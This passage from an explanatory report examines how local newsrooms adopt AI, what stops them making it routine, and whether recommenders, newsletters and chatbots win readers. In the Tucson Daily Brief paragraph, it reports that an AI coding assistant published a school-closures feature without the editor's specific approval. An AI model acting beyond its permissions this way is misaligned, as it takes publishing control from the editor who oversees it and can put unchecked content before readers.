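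Translation is common in Padejski's catalogue, but there are few detailed local examples. The Associated Press has worked on translating weather alerts, according to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with AI assistance. Alerts suit automation because they arrive in a standard format, repeat the same phrases and go out of date within hours. But a mistranslated instruction could send people the wrong way. The small newsrooms that would gain most from AI translation are also the least likely to employ the fluent speaker needed to check it.

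### Audio, video and the web

Shaw Media, another of the Lab's participants, used a text-to-speech model to turn its written stories into audio. Journalists have already reported and edited these stories, so the main things left to check are pronunciation and the handling of names and numbers. The company then launched playlists of the five most-read stories in each of six counties. Managing editor John Sahly said feedback in the first two weeks was positive, especially from former residents who wanted to keep in touch with their hometowns. He gave no listening figures, and people who write in about a new feature are often the ones who like it.

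WISH-TV in Indianapolis uses AI to turn broadcast reports into articles for its website, and a note on the article tells readers this. A broadcast script depends on pictures and spoken interviews, so the model has to add attribution and reorder the text for readers who can't see who is talking. The person checking the article can compare it with the finished broadcast, which makes this one of the easier tasks to supervise.

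Generating new video is more controversial. Black Indy Live's audience both loved and hated its AI newsreader. Compton welcomes reformatting and translation because they help more people use a story. But Alex Mahadevan, who teaches AI to journalists at Poynter, told Compton that using AI to imitate a human being is "a bridge too far", even if it is clearly labelled.

### Outlets where AI does most of the production

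A few publishers have designed their whole operation around AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps such as searching for news, writing an article and checking it. J·Index, a catalogue by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 such outlets. It covers 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*. Kahn (2026) interviewed five of the people behind these outlets in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*.

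Kahn also describes two outlets that are not local but show how much human review varies. At RuntimeWire, an American technology site, founder Ryan Merket noticed a disclosure about OpenAI in a security conference transcript and judged it newsworthy. His AI agents compared it with official materials and earlier records, and the story went live about six minutes later. At Redazione Zero in Italy, the agents also choose the news. Two of them gather stories each morning, others write the articles under a public charter, and separate AI checkers can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, does not review or approve stories beforehand. He reduces the risk by banning crime and court reporting, which a local newspaper could hardly do without.

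Local outlets of this kind mostly take their facts from material that others have put online. Moj Kraj, in Croatia, draws on more than 2,000 sources to cover over 124 localities. It produces roughly 100 drafts a day, and 20 to 30 score high enough on neutrality and other measures to be published, Abu-Fadel reports. An obituary with the wrong day of death still passed this scoring when two sources disagreed. At Journal Métro in Montreal, the editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is the only human employee and verifies every draft.

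Tucson Daily Brief reviews its output according to risk. De Leon edits each meeting report, but nobody reads the morning roundup of other outlets' stories and official releases before it goes out. An AI coding assistant once published a feature about school closures without De Leon's specific approval, and it now needs explicit permission to change anything readers can see.

Patch, a network of American community news sites, applies a similar division to whole towns. It uses AI to compile morning newsletters from residents' submissions and websites that its staff have vetted. Mike Carraggi, a product manager there, told GBH News that this had allowed Patch to expand from 1,200 communities to more than 7,000 within months without extra staff. He describes Patch as a platform rather than a publisher in places where it has no full-time reporter. This distinction is fair, because a newsletter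 that collects existing items can only be as good as the reporting already available in the town.

The most ambitious local project is Daily News, which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Ancestry.com, launched in October 2026. Its articles rely on Allen's earlier company, Citizen Portal, which collects government documents and transcripts of municipal meetings and uses AI to pick out notable items and summarise them. Anyone the company accepts can use this material to run a newspaper for $299 a month or more. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, Riddhi Setty counted 45 publications in early December, 34 with a human editor and 11 labelled as having no local editor yet.

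Editors may not check every article, since they choose how many decisions to make themselves and can leave the rest to AI. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, runs the San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland editions and spends four to six hours a day on all three. Articles carry the name of a "desk" instead of a reporter. The company also uses AI to score each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but only after publication, so the score can't stop a mistake from reaching readers.

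Daily News has begun recruiting editors in Colorado, including in towns that already have a newspaper. The editors need no journalism experience, according to its website. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, told Hutchins (2026), in *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?*, that a clearly labelled digest of meetings could be useful in a place with very little coverage. But he worries that residents will think the town's news needs are being met, which would make it harder to raise support for the reporting that is still missing.

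Established companies are also moving towards automation. McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers, told its staff at a meeting in November that it would embed AI agents "directly into the daily workflow", according to a recording described by Keierleber (2026) in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Executives said little about local news at the meeting. The company has also launched four websites that feature AI-generated articles and sponsored content on true crime, life on the southern coast, the outdoors and college sports.

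## Why has so little AI use become routine process?

Putting an AI tool into routine use is now harder than building one. In a field report on newsroom AI released by the Cronkite School, Djordje Padejski concludes that costs have fallen so far that technical capacity no longer limits experiments. A few journalists can now build a working prototype quickly, but it becomes routine only if somebody connects it to the company's other systems, checks its output and keeps it running. That work takes staff time every month, and a small company may get too little back to justify it. This probably explains much of why only 16% of the organisations in the LMC's study had embedded AI.

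### From a habit to a process

Suppose a reporter sometimes pastes the transcript of a council meeting into ChatGPT and asks what happened. To turn this habit into a service that covers every council in the county, the newspaper would need six things:

1. A fixed trigger and input. The service starts when a council posts a new recording, whether or not a reporter remembers to look. It always receives the recording, the agenda and a current list of councillors' names.
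2. A tested prompt or program. Before the launch, an editor runs it on perhaps ten past meetings that the newspaper covered and compares the drafts with the published stories. The wording then stays the same until somebody has tested a change.
3. A link to the publishing system. Each draft arrives where editors already work, with links to the matching moments in the recording. (A sales department would need a link to its customer database instead.)
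4. A named checker. One editor compares the votes, sums of money, names and quotations with the recording or the official minutes, and decides whether to publish. A second editor covers holidays.
5. A record of errors. The checker writes down each mistake and its cause, so that the newspaper can tell whether a new version of the model has made the drafts worse.
6. An owner who maintains it. When a council moves its videos to another website, the service may simply stop producing reports on that council. The owner has to notice and repair it.

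Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, has a working version called Assembly. The Chronicle's Online Journalism Awards entry, *San Francisco Chronicle Excellence in AI Innovation*, describes more than 200 scrapers, programs that read websites automatically, which look for new meetings every hour. The tool transcribes the meetings, picks out keywords and writes summaries. Reporters make calls and check facts before writing anything, according to INMA's *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*. Hearst has a central team of engineers, AI developers and designers for such work. It probably needs one to maintain that many scrapers, since any of the government websites they read can change without notice.

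Michigan Radio made AI routine for a smaller part of the job, transcription. Its in-house program, Minutes, had transcribed more than 5,000 recordings from over 40 cities by 2023, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI programs be trusted to report the news?* Reporters searched the transcripts and wrote the stories themselves. A transcript saves less time per story than a full AI draft does, but reporters need to verify only the passages they use.

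### How much time a process saves

The monthly saving from a meeting service is

time saved = *N* × (*M* − *A* − *C*) − *E* × *R* − *U*,

where *N* is the number of meetings, *M* the minutes needed to cover one by hand, *A* the minutes staff spend running the AI and *C* the minutes they spend checking its draft. *E* is the number of errors that get through, *R* the time it takes to repair each one, and *U* the monthly upkeep.

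Suppose an AI service handles 40 meetings a month that would each take 180 minutes by hand. Running the AI takes 5 minutes per meeting and checking takes 45, so the service saves 130 minutes per meeting, or 5,200 a month. Fixing four errors at an hour each uses 240 of those minutes, and 20 hours of upkeep uses another 1,200. That leaves a saving of 3,760 minutes, or about 63 hours.

The result depends heavily on checking time, because each extra minute of checking per meeting adds 40 minutes of work a month. The table varies only the checking time and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

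| Checking time per meeting | Hours saved per month |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 63 |
| 90 minutes | 33 |
| 120 minutes | 13 |
| 139 minutes | 0 |
| 180 minutes | −27 |

Forty-five minutes may be optimistic. In November 2024, an AI newsletter from Civic Sunlight, the company Tom Cochran helped start in Maine, told readers in Concord, New Hampshire, that their city council had approved funding for a sports field and an activity centre. The council had only discussed the field, and the centre had already opened. The Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by A.I* (2024) quotes the paper's city reporter, Catherine McLaughlin, who had covered the meeting and could see the mistake at once. An editor who had not been there would have needed to find the passage in the recording and perhaps look up old budgets.

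Omissions take even longer to find. For Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, a team gave four chatbots transcripts and minutes from local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York in 2025. The short summaries contained almost no made-up information, but the long ones, of about 500 words, left out roughly half of the facts, as Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article* reports. Newer models probably do better, but an editor checking a draft for important omissions still has to go through the record of the whole meeting, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

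The number of meetings matters too, because upkeep takes about as much time for a few meetings as for many. If one report in ten contains an error, each meeting in the example saves 124 minutes before upkeep, so the newspaper needs about ten meetings a month to break even. With four, it would lose about 12 hours a month. A chain that runs one service for all its newspapers can spread the upkeep across them, while an independent weekly has to handle all of it itself.

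The formula also assumes that somebody would otherwise have covered all 40 meetings by hand, which would take 120 hours. Many newspapers could not do that. The Illinois Times in Springfield has one full-time staff reporter and can't always get to city council meetings, as Ownbey and Rosen explain in *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights*. For a newspaper like that, the service in the example would add about 57 hours of work a month and save none. The newspaper would get coverage of 40 meetings in return, which may well be worth having, but it would need to find the money for those hours elsewhere.

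### What gets in the way

Small staffs are the most obvious obstacle. The American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, supports 54 newsrooms that employ more than 700 full-time staff, or about 13 each, according to Aspen Digital. Because these newsrooms have already attracted a national funder, many others are probably smaller. Local reporters also have more to cover. The average reporter covered 3.8 levels of government in 2000 and 10 in 2020, counting bodies such as counties, school boards and special districts, according to *AI and the Future of Local News* (Lu, 2025). The staff who would have to check and maintain a meeting service are often already too busy to attend the meetings.

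Large national outlets can make this somebody's job. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026*, by FT Strategies (the Financial Times's consultancy) and WAN-IFRA (an international publishers' association), describes a role at CNN for an editor who can code, shadows reporters to find problems that AI could solve, and builds the prototypes. A newsroom of 13 would have to give up a large part of its reporting to create such a post.

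A lack of skills also limits AI use. The same study surveyed 448 people in 86 countries, mostly editorial leaders. Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, an article published in association with FT Strategies, reports that 61% of respondents blamed a lack of technical skills or AI expertise for holding back wider use. The same percentage of newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills, and where training existed, it was often too generic for journalists. Europe supplied 43% of the sample, so the percentages may not hold for American local media, and FT Strategies sells advice on these matters. But small American newspapers are unlikely to train their staff more than this group did.

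Even choosing a tool takes expertise. Partnership on AI's *Local News* describes a database that the nonprofit built because local newsrooms lacked the time and knowledge to compare products. The database lists what each tool does, what it costs and what skills it requires.

Many companies also don't know which problem they want to solve. In the international survey, 45% named unclear uses or strategic direction as a barrier. Fran Wills of the LMC advises publishers to find their bottlenecks before they buy expensive software. If the editor in the meeting example has 15 hours a month for checking, and each report takes 45 minutes, the editor can check 20 reports. A better drafting tool would only lengthen the queue. The newspaper would gain more from faster checks, or from choosing the 20 meetings that matter most. Wills also told Abu-Fadel that publishers should test new uses gradually and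 not chase each new model. Padejski's catalogue supports this, since its most prominent projects solved a specific journalistic problem and did not necessarily use the most advanced technology.

The way newsrooms measure AI's success makes it harder to fund a routine process for using it. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA found that 42% judge AI mainly by time saved, while 28% use engagement, volume or revenue. If 12 people each save ten minutes a day, the newsroom gains two hours, but those hours don't appear in the accounts and can't pay for someone to take responsibility for the next tool.

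The evidence about old software and poor data is less direct. The LMC's AI Accelerator starts by examining each company's systems, which suggests the LMC expects to find problems there. In the international survey, however, more respondents saw gaps in skills and talent as a barrier to their goals (38%) than limited technology (25%). Skills and technology are hard to separate, though, because a company with a good engineer can connect an old publishing system to a new tool, while one without has to copy each draft across by hand, 40 times a month in the meeting example.

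Poor data also causes errors that look like failures of the model. McLaughlin thought the Concord newsletter had gone wrong because the AI lacked context. A list of past council votes and finished projects, in a form that software can read, might have prevented the mistake. At many newspapers, that information is spread across old stories and the memories of longtime council reporters.

Without rules, a useful AI tool may not spread beyond the person using it. A reporter may summarise transcripts with a chatbot for months without telling anyone, but the newspaper can't make this routine until it decides who may approve a draft and who answers for a mistake. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* highlights the survey's finding that 57% of newsrooms have no AI representation in their organisations, which suggests that often nobody has the authority to make these decisions. Most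 of the American newspapers in Russell and colleagues' disclosure check also had no public AI policy.

Software subscriptions are a fairly small part of the cost. In the 2025 chatbot test, the paid plans ranged from $20 to $200 a month. If staff time costs $30 an hour, the 20 hours of upkeep in the example come to $600, three times the price of the most expensive plan. A publisher can instead pay someone else to maintain the process, as the editors of Daily News editions do. Once subscriptions have covered those editors' monthly fee, the platform takes half of any further revenue, the Columbia Journalism Review reports.

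In the international survey, 52% named cultural resistance or scepticism as an obstacle, almost as many as named missing skills. Some of this scepticism is justified. Staff at The Beacon told Newspack that they remained hesitant partly because models still make things up, and the Concord newsletter shows that their concern was reasonable. Reporters who will have to answer complaints from the council have good reason to ask how the newspaper will check AI drafts.

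Other objections concern jobs. In the international survey, 43% of respondents agreed that AI would reduce the number of people in their newsroom within three years. Such forecasts can be too high. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), which covers many industries, the share of respondents who had expected job losses a year earlier was about double the share who now reported any. But fear is enough to slow the embedding of AI, because employees have to explain exactly how they work, and few will do so gladly if they think the company wants to replace them. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA add that AI plans too often come from outside the newsroom, and recommend involving journalists in them.

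### Local media and other industries

Companies in other industries also report using AI much more than they build it into their work. Search Engine Journal's *Why 88% Of Companies Are Using AI Wrong* (2026) reports that 88% of companies mainly use AI as a tool, while 12% have made it into a system. The figures come from Notion's *The State of Global AI Transformation* (2026), a survey of 6,118 professionals in ten markets between March and May 2026. Notion sells workplace software with AI features, so it gains if companies believe they are behind.

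Notion sorted respondents into four levels. Most (57%) were at the first, where people use separate AI tools to draft and brainstorm. Another 31% were at the second, where AI is an assistant, 10% were at the third, where it works as a teammate, and 2% were at the fourth, where agents run important processes from start to finish. The 12% figure combines the top two levels. Including the second level would have raised it to 43%, and counting only the fourth would have lowered it to 2%. The survey also counted people rather than companies, so a large employer could appear many times, which makes "88% of companies" imprecise.

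The 12% and the LMC's 16% are similar but measure different things. Among respondents at Notion's top two levels, 55% reported that their organisation had integrated AI with existing systems and 42% that it had a framework for governance and oversight, compared with 37% and 26% at the lower levels. Many of the more than half at the top levels who did not report an oversight framework might not meet a definition of embedding that requires a named owner and a check. In *Productivity Lab Findings*, Altemus (2026) reports that ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring work, analysed 120,620 workers and placed 2% at the stage where AI transforms workflows. The LMC's members do not seem unusually slow by any of these measures, though the definitions vary too much for a ranking.

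Software development offers better evidence on why heavy use may change so little. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affected each stage of the work, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. The researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, so the fairest comparison is probably between the 140% rise in coding activity and the 30% rise in releases, which is still a large gap.

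Demirer and colleagues attribute it to weak links, the steps that people still have to do and that have not sped up as much, such as reviewing, testing and releasing what AI writes. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that if human work became 10% more expensive relative to AI, developers would shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5%, because they can't easily do without either. More apps appeared in the app stores, but total use of apps did not rise.

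Newsrooms have similar weak links. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA found that editors expect reporters to spend 38% of the week on production, which includes writing, editing, fact-checking and formatting. If AI halved this production time, it would free 19% of the week. The other 62% goes to research, interviews, meetings and other work that a drafting tool doesn't change. As with the apps, producing more stories doesn't necessarily bring more readers.

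### When an informal habit is enough

Companies often shouldn't want to embed AI, although the argument so far assumes they should. Suppose the newspaper in the example has no meeting service, and its reporters paste transcripts into a chatbot themselves, which takes 15 minutes per meeting instead of 5. If checking and errors stay the same and there is nothing to maintain, they save 76 hours a month, 13 more than with the embedded service. The service would save as much only if it also cut each check by 20 minutes, for instance by linking every claim to the recording.

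The comparison makes the habit look somewhat better than it is. Reporters who have to remember 40 meetings will miss some, and the habit may end when the most enthusiastic one leaves. Nobody will record errors, so the newspaper won't learn which kinds recur. But these losses are small for a newspaper that covers four meetings a month, and a shared page of instructions would prevent most of them.

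Informal use may already provide much of the available gain elsewhere too. In McKinsey's survey, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, which McKinsey contrasts with the financial effect on whole companies. That figure may be too high, because people are poor judges of their own time savings. If it is roughly right, a company that embeds AI in a process should count only the gains beyond those its staff already get from using AI informally.

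Some tasks are too rare to be worth building into a routine. A newspaper might use an election-results tool twice a year, and by the second time both the model and the county's website may have changed, so somebody would have to test the tool again. Other tasks are too sensitive to make routine. When a parent accuses a teacher by name at a school board meeting, the editor has to weigh fairness, libel and the interests of the children involved, and should consider each case individually.

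Saving time may also be the wrong aim for coverage of public meetings. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* argues that discussions of AI in local news should focus less on efficiency and more on residents' own concerns and observations. Its main example is City Bureau's Documenters programme, which pays people to take notes at meetings. A resident in the room can notice things that a transcript will not contain, such as who left angry and what people were saying in the corridor, but the formula above counts the note-takers' hours only as a cost.

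Building AI into routine process makes most sense for tasks that come up very often, are much the same each time and do little harm when they go wrong. Choosing which stories to put in each subscriber's newsletter is a good example.

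## Can AI help local media gain readers?

AI can help people who already visit a news site find more to read, but there is little evidence that it brings local media new readers. The best controlled tests come from national newspapers in Norway and Denmark, and they measured clicks by existing visitors. The evidence from American local outlets is mostly project descriptions, plus a few claims from publishers and vendors.

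### What counts as a larger audience

Reach is the number of different people who visit in a given period, and frequency is the average number of visits per person. Returning visitors are those who also came in an earlier period, such as the month before. Suppose 10,000 people visit a county newspaper's website in a month, averaging 2.5 visits each and 1.5 articles per visit. The table shows three ways to get 20% more article views.

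| | Now | Better recommendations | More frequent visits | New readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reach) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Visits per person (frequency) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Articles per visit | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Article views | 37,500 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |

A recommender mainly changes how many articles people read per visit, so reading can rise 20% without the publisher gaining any readers.

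Better recommendations could still increase reach indirectly by bringing people back. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 visitors return the next month, and 6,000 new or lapsed readers join them. If the return rate rose from 40% to 50% and the 6,000 kept coming each month, the monthly audience would gradually grow to 6,000 / (1 − 0.5), or 12,000. Most tests measure only clicks, but a good test would also measure how many people return.

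Reach can also be a poor guide to local readership. Local News Now, which runs three sites in northern Virginia, reaches 2.4 million readers a month, who view about 85 million pages a year, according to News Machines. That is only about three pages per reader per month. The three communities have roughly 1.5 million residents, so the 2.4 million must include many outsiders, or people counted more than once because they use several devices.

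### Article recommendation

The Shorenstein Center (2015) criticised local newspaper sites for lacking personalised recommendations that lead readers from one article to the next. The Brown Institute, a joint venture of Columbia Journalism School and Stanford's School of Engineering, later set up the Local News Lab to bring machine learning to small and medium-sized newsrooms. The lab began with a paywall that would adapt to each reader (Nieman Lab, *The Brown Institute's Local News Lab is developing "smart paywalls"*, 2020). Article recommendation then became its core product, according to the Brown Institute. The lab worked on recommendations with The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Texas Tribune. NYU Tandon's *AI & Local News Initiative Organizations* mentions both projects but gives no results for either.

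A recommender needs a record of which articles each reader saw and opened. Some local newsrooms had the software to collect this in 2020 and others did not, Nieman Lab reported. The system takes a pool of recent articles, scores each one for a particular reader, and puts the highest scores first. Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper, gives each article four scores from 0 to 100 and combines them as

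total = 0.4 × popularity + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × past click rate + 0.2 × personal interest.

Suppose a school story scores 40, 90 and 50 on the first three measures, and a football story scores 70, 60 and 60. Without personal interest, the football story leads by 52 points to 44. For a parent whose interest scores are 90 for schools and 10 for football, the school story leads by 62 to 54.

The personal score comes from collaborative filtering, which uses the habits of other readers. The system builds a table with a row for each reader and a column for each article, and marks which articles each reader clicked. It looks for patterns, such as people who read about schools also reading about housing, and uses them to estimate how much each reader would like the articles they haven't opened.

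#### More clicks from the same readers

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a 34-day test of this system on about 58,000 Aftenposten subscribers, starting on 30 November 2023. A randomly chosen half saw the personalised order, and the other half saw an order based on only the first three scores. The click-through rate, the share of displayed articles that readers opened, was 52.4% without personalisation and 60.1% with it, a relative increase of 14.6%.

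Most of that difference came from readers scrolling less. The personalised group saw 11.7% fewer articles and opened 1.17% more, or about one extra article for every seven subscribers over the whole test. They benefited from finding what they wanted faster, but they hardly read more. The system worked best for people who were already loyal, raising the click-through rate by 21% among the most active readers and 10% among the least active.

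The test could not detect new readers because it covered only people who had subscribed for at least two months and opened at least one article during it. Holzleitner and colleagues, three of whom work for Aftenposten's owner, interpret the higher engagement as a sign of loyalty, but they did not measure cancellations.

An older Google News test with 10,000 users comes closer to measuring audience growth. Holzleitner and colleagues describe it in their review of earlier work. A new recommender raised the click-through rate on recommended stories by 30% over the previous one. The site-wide rate did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other stories, but people visited 14% more often. A local newspaper would struggle to repeat this, because Google News can draw on many publishers to suit a reader with unusual interests, while a county newspaper may have only ten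 new stories on a given day.

#### Too little data

Aftenposten's model learns only from articles with at least 100 clicks in the past 21 days. Suppose a local newspaper publishes 300 stories a month and has 1,000 digital subscribers who each open 12 a month, about as many as Aftenposten's readers opened in the test. Its stories would average 40 clicks each, and most would never reach 100. News also goes out of date quickly. Hertsch (2026), in *Kairos*, notes that most clicks on an article come within 48 hours of publication, often before a conventional system has enough data to recommend it.

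Comparing texts instead of readers avoids much of this problem. Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026), in *ZoRRO*, describe a simple system that needs no training on readers' clicks. A language model turns each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system compares new articles with those the reader has already opened. An article's score is

*e*^(−0.015*t*) × the sum of (text similarity + 1 if the category matches),

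where *t* is the article's age in hours and the sum covers the reader's past articles. The first part halves about every 46 hours, so new stories have an advantage. A report on the school budget can rank highly for a parent before anyone has clicked on it. The system still knows nothing about a first-time visitor, though, which limits its use for winning new readers.

Kruse and colleagues tested it for six days in November 2024 on about 460,000 users of Ekstra Bladet, a national Danish tabloid. Users clicked on 4.19% of its recommendations, compared with 4.33% for a neural network trained on past clicks and 2.96% for a list of the most popular articles. A small publisher could therefore get most of the benefit from a cheap system. But all three methods chose from 250 recent articles, and a newspaper that publishes five stories a day takes 50 days to produce that many. Its readers may be able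 to see a whole week's news on the home page, which leaves little to recommend.

#### Evidence from local newspapers

*A Hybrid Recommendation Framework for Enhancing User Engagement in Local News* (2025) proposes a recommender for local outlets, with one model for stories about the region and another for general news. Its developers tested it on artificial data modelled on a Syracuse newspaper and on past data from Ekstra Bladet, but not with live readers. Such tests can mislead, as in the Danish study, where the simple system beat the neural network on past data but narrowly lost to it in the live test.

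The most relevant result from an American regional newspaper is a claim by Froomle, which sells recommendation software. It reports an A/B test at The Boston Globe, in which different visitors saw different versions of the home page. A "Recommended for you" section had twice the click-through rate of a list of popular articles, and readers clicked on 3.5 times as many different articles. This is a better design than a before-and-after comparison, but readers may have clicked less on other parts of the page, as they apparently did at Google News. The Globe also has far more stories and readers than most local outlets.

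A recommender that increases clicks may still promote the wrong stories. Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026), in *What do news readers want?*, studied about 605 million article visits at a newspaper in a large American city between 2020 and 2023. The stories that drew the most visits were often different from those that led people to subscribe. The researchers estimate that readers would pay about twice as much for an average article from the local news staff as for one from the entertainment staff. The choice of recommender also affects how much news it promotes. At Ekstra Bladet, news made up 47% of the simple system's recommendations and 21% of the neural network's, although their click rates were almost equal.

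The same American newspaper recorded about 1.2 billion visits to its site, twice the number of article visits, so in at least half of the site visits the person opened no article. Many of these visitors might have welcomed a better suggestion, though some will have wanted only to glance at the headlines.

### Newsletters and alerts

A newsletter can bring back people who had not planned to visit the site that day, so it is more likely than a recommendation on the site to get readers to visit more often. To personalise one, a publisher asks subscribers what interests them or infers it from their clicks. Asking suits small outlets because it doesn't require a history of clicks. Software scores the new stories for each subscriber and fills most of the email with the highest-scoring ones, while an editor can reserve the rest for news that everyone should see. An alert works similarly but goes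 out as soon as a story's score passes a set level.

In September 2024 the Texas Tribune introduced a tool from the research organisation aLayer that let readers register and select three topics (Texas Tribune, 2024). The partnership ended that December and the tool disappeared from the site. The reasons may have had nothing to do with readers, but there is no published evidence that they came back more often.

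Publishers can also tailor newsletters by place, with or without AI. The Lenfest Local Lab, which began in 2018 and later joined The Philadelphia Inquirer, produced The Hook for residents of the Fishtown neighbourhood. Editor and Publisher reported that one edition led with the reopening of a bagel shop. The lab closed in 2022, according to Beck (2022). AI now makes such newsletters much cheaper to compile, as Patch's rapid expansion shows, but the number of communities with a newsletter is weak evidence of how many people open it.

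In January 2025, ARLnow, one of Local News Now's three sites, launched ProUpdate, a newsletter for paying members that contains AI-generated summaries of local news, with human oversight. News Machines reports the publisher's experience rather than a controlled test, so it is hard to separate the effect of the AI summaries from the effect of offering members another newsletter.

Building a personalised newsletter is harder than the research on recommendation might suggest. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes work on POPROX, a research platform that sends volunteers a daily selection of Associated Press stories. The team had unexpected difficulty with features that publishers commonly offer, and found surprising gaps in the research. A local outlet could learn more from its own trial. For three months, it could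 send a random half of its subscribers the personalised edition and the other half the standard one, then compare how many days people in each group visited the site and how many unsubscribed.

### Headline tests

In an automated headline test, an editor or a language model writes several headlines for the same story. The site shows them to different visitors at random and counts the clicks. Some systems gradually show the leading headline to more visitors, and an editor or the software eventually makes it permanent. AI makes it easy to write a dozen headlines, but the test still needs enough visitors to choose between them.

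For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each headline needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

visitors, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two click rates. If 3% of visitors click on one headline and 3.3% on the other, each needs about 53,000. A site with 5,000 home page visitors a day would take three weeks to finish the test, long after most people had stopped reading the story. If the better headline gets 4.5%, about 2,500 visitors each are enough, and the test takes a day. Small outlets can therefore find only the headlines that are much better or much worse than the rest, and every extra alternative slows the test down.

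A home page test also includes only people who are already on the site. A headline that does best there might attract new readers on social media or in search results, but the outlet would have to test it there to find out.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Case Study* describes a broader kind of test that can cover page design as well as content. The site randomly assigns each visitor to a control or experiment group and uses a browser cookie to keep them in it on later visits. The newspaper plans to track newsletter subscriptions as well as clicks, which is sensible because newsletters give it a way to bring readers back. The main weakness is that a cookie identifies a browser rather than a person. Someone who reads on both a phone and a laptop could end up in both groups, which would make any real effect look smaller.

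### Translation

Translation can bring in people who can't comfortably read the original story, whom no headline or recommender would reach. An AI model translates the finished story, a fluent speaker checks it, and the outlet publishes it on a separate page that people can find and share. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 monthly visitors, and 8,000 adults in its county read Spanish but little English. If 5% of those adults visited in a month, the newspaper would gain 400 readers, or 4%.

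Visits to the Spanish pages would overstate the gain, because some would come from bilingual people who already read the newspaper in English. The newspaper could estimate the overlap by asking visitors to those pages whether they had used the site before. It would also have to publicize the pages, perhaps through Spanish-language radio or community groups, since people who have never been able to read the newspaper are unlikely to check its website. Padejski's catalogue can't show whether newsrooms' translation projects brought in new readers.

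### Chatbots that answer from the archive

An archive chatbot works like the document-search tools reporters use, but answers readers' questions from the outlet's own stories. In principle, this could make years of old reporting useful again and give people a reason to visit between news events. The Center for Innovation and Sustainability in Local Media (CISLM), at the University of North Carolina, helped four outlets in the American Southeast try chatbots in 2025. Some answered questions about local news, while the one at The News Reporter in Whiteville, North Carolina, handled subscriptions, advertisements and obituaries.

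People barely used the four chatbots. CISLM's *Why we built an audience-focused research project to test AI chatbots* reports 185 queries in 45 days, or about one per bot per day, so the bots reached at most 185 people. About a third of conversations ended with "I don't know", and bots that did not update automatically often failed on questions about the latest news. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people who used a bot came back more often.

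Bots with a narrow purpose did best, and one newsroom received fewer repetitive customer service calls. Saving staff time this way doesn't attract readers, but it may be a better reason for a small outlet to have a chatbot. Each bot took less than a month to build, and the newsrooms had no technologists on staff. Keeping the bots up to date was the hardest part.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's tool, Dewey, searches a much larger archive and answers queries in ordinary language from half a century of material. Dewey came out of the Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in 11 newsrooms to work on practical problems, including audience growth. Glaser (2026), in *Solution Set*, highlights Dewey and three other projects, which analyse council videos, process sensitive tips and look for newsworthy data. All four mainly help people find or handle information, and Glaser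 gives no audience figures for them.

### How large is the unused opportunity?

The LMC is probably right that local media have made little use of AI to gain readers, but the tests so far don't show that they are missing a large opportunity. If a local newspaper matched Aftenposten's result, its existing readers would open about 1% more articles. In AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*, Fran Wills says local media companies' traffic has fallen by 25% to 50%. After a 25% fall in visits, people would have to open a third more articles per visit to bring the total number opened back to its old level.

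Some local outlets might gain more than Aftenposten did. The newspaper gave personal interest only a fifth of the weight in ranking stories, and its front page already adapted to popularity and recency before the test. A newspaper that shows everyone the same list all day has more room to improve. The test also lasted only about a month, and people may take longer to change how often they visit.

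The LMC could help test whether AI brings in readers, because its members run thousands of outlets. A single small site has too few visitors for a reliable test, but 40 sites could run the same test and pool their results. To measure new readers, they would have to introduce an AI tool at 20 randomly chosen sites and compare the growth in local visitors there with the growth at the other 20. Assigning individual visitors to groups wouldn't work, because people who have never visited a site can't be assigned.

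## How much traffic does AI search take, and can licensing make up for it?

AI search is taking visits from local news sites, but it probably explains only part of the fall in their traffic, since much of that fall came before AI answers were common. Licensing could replace some of the lost income if local media negotiate as a group, though no published terms yet show what a small outlet would earn.

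### How an AI answer replaces a click

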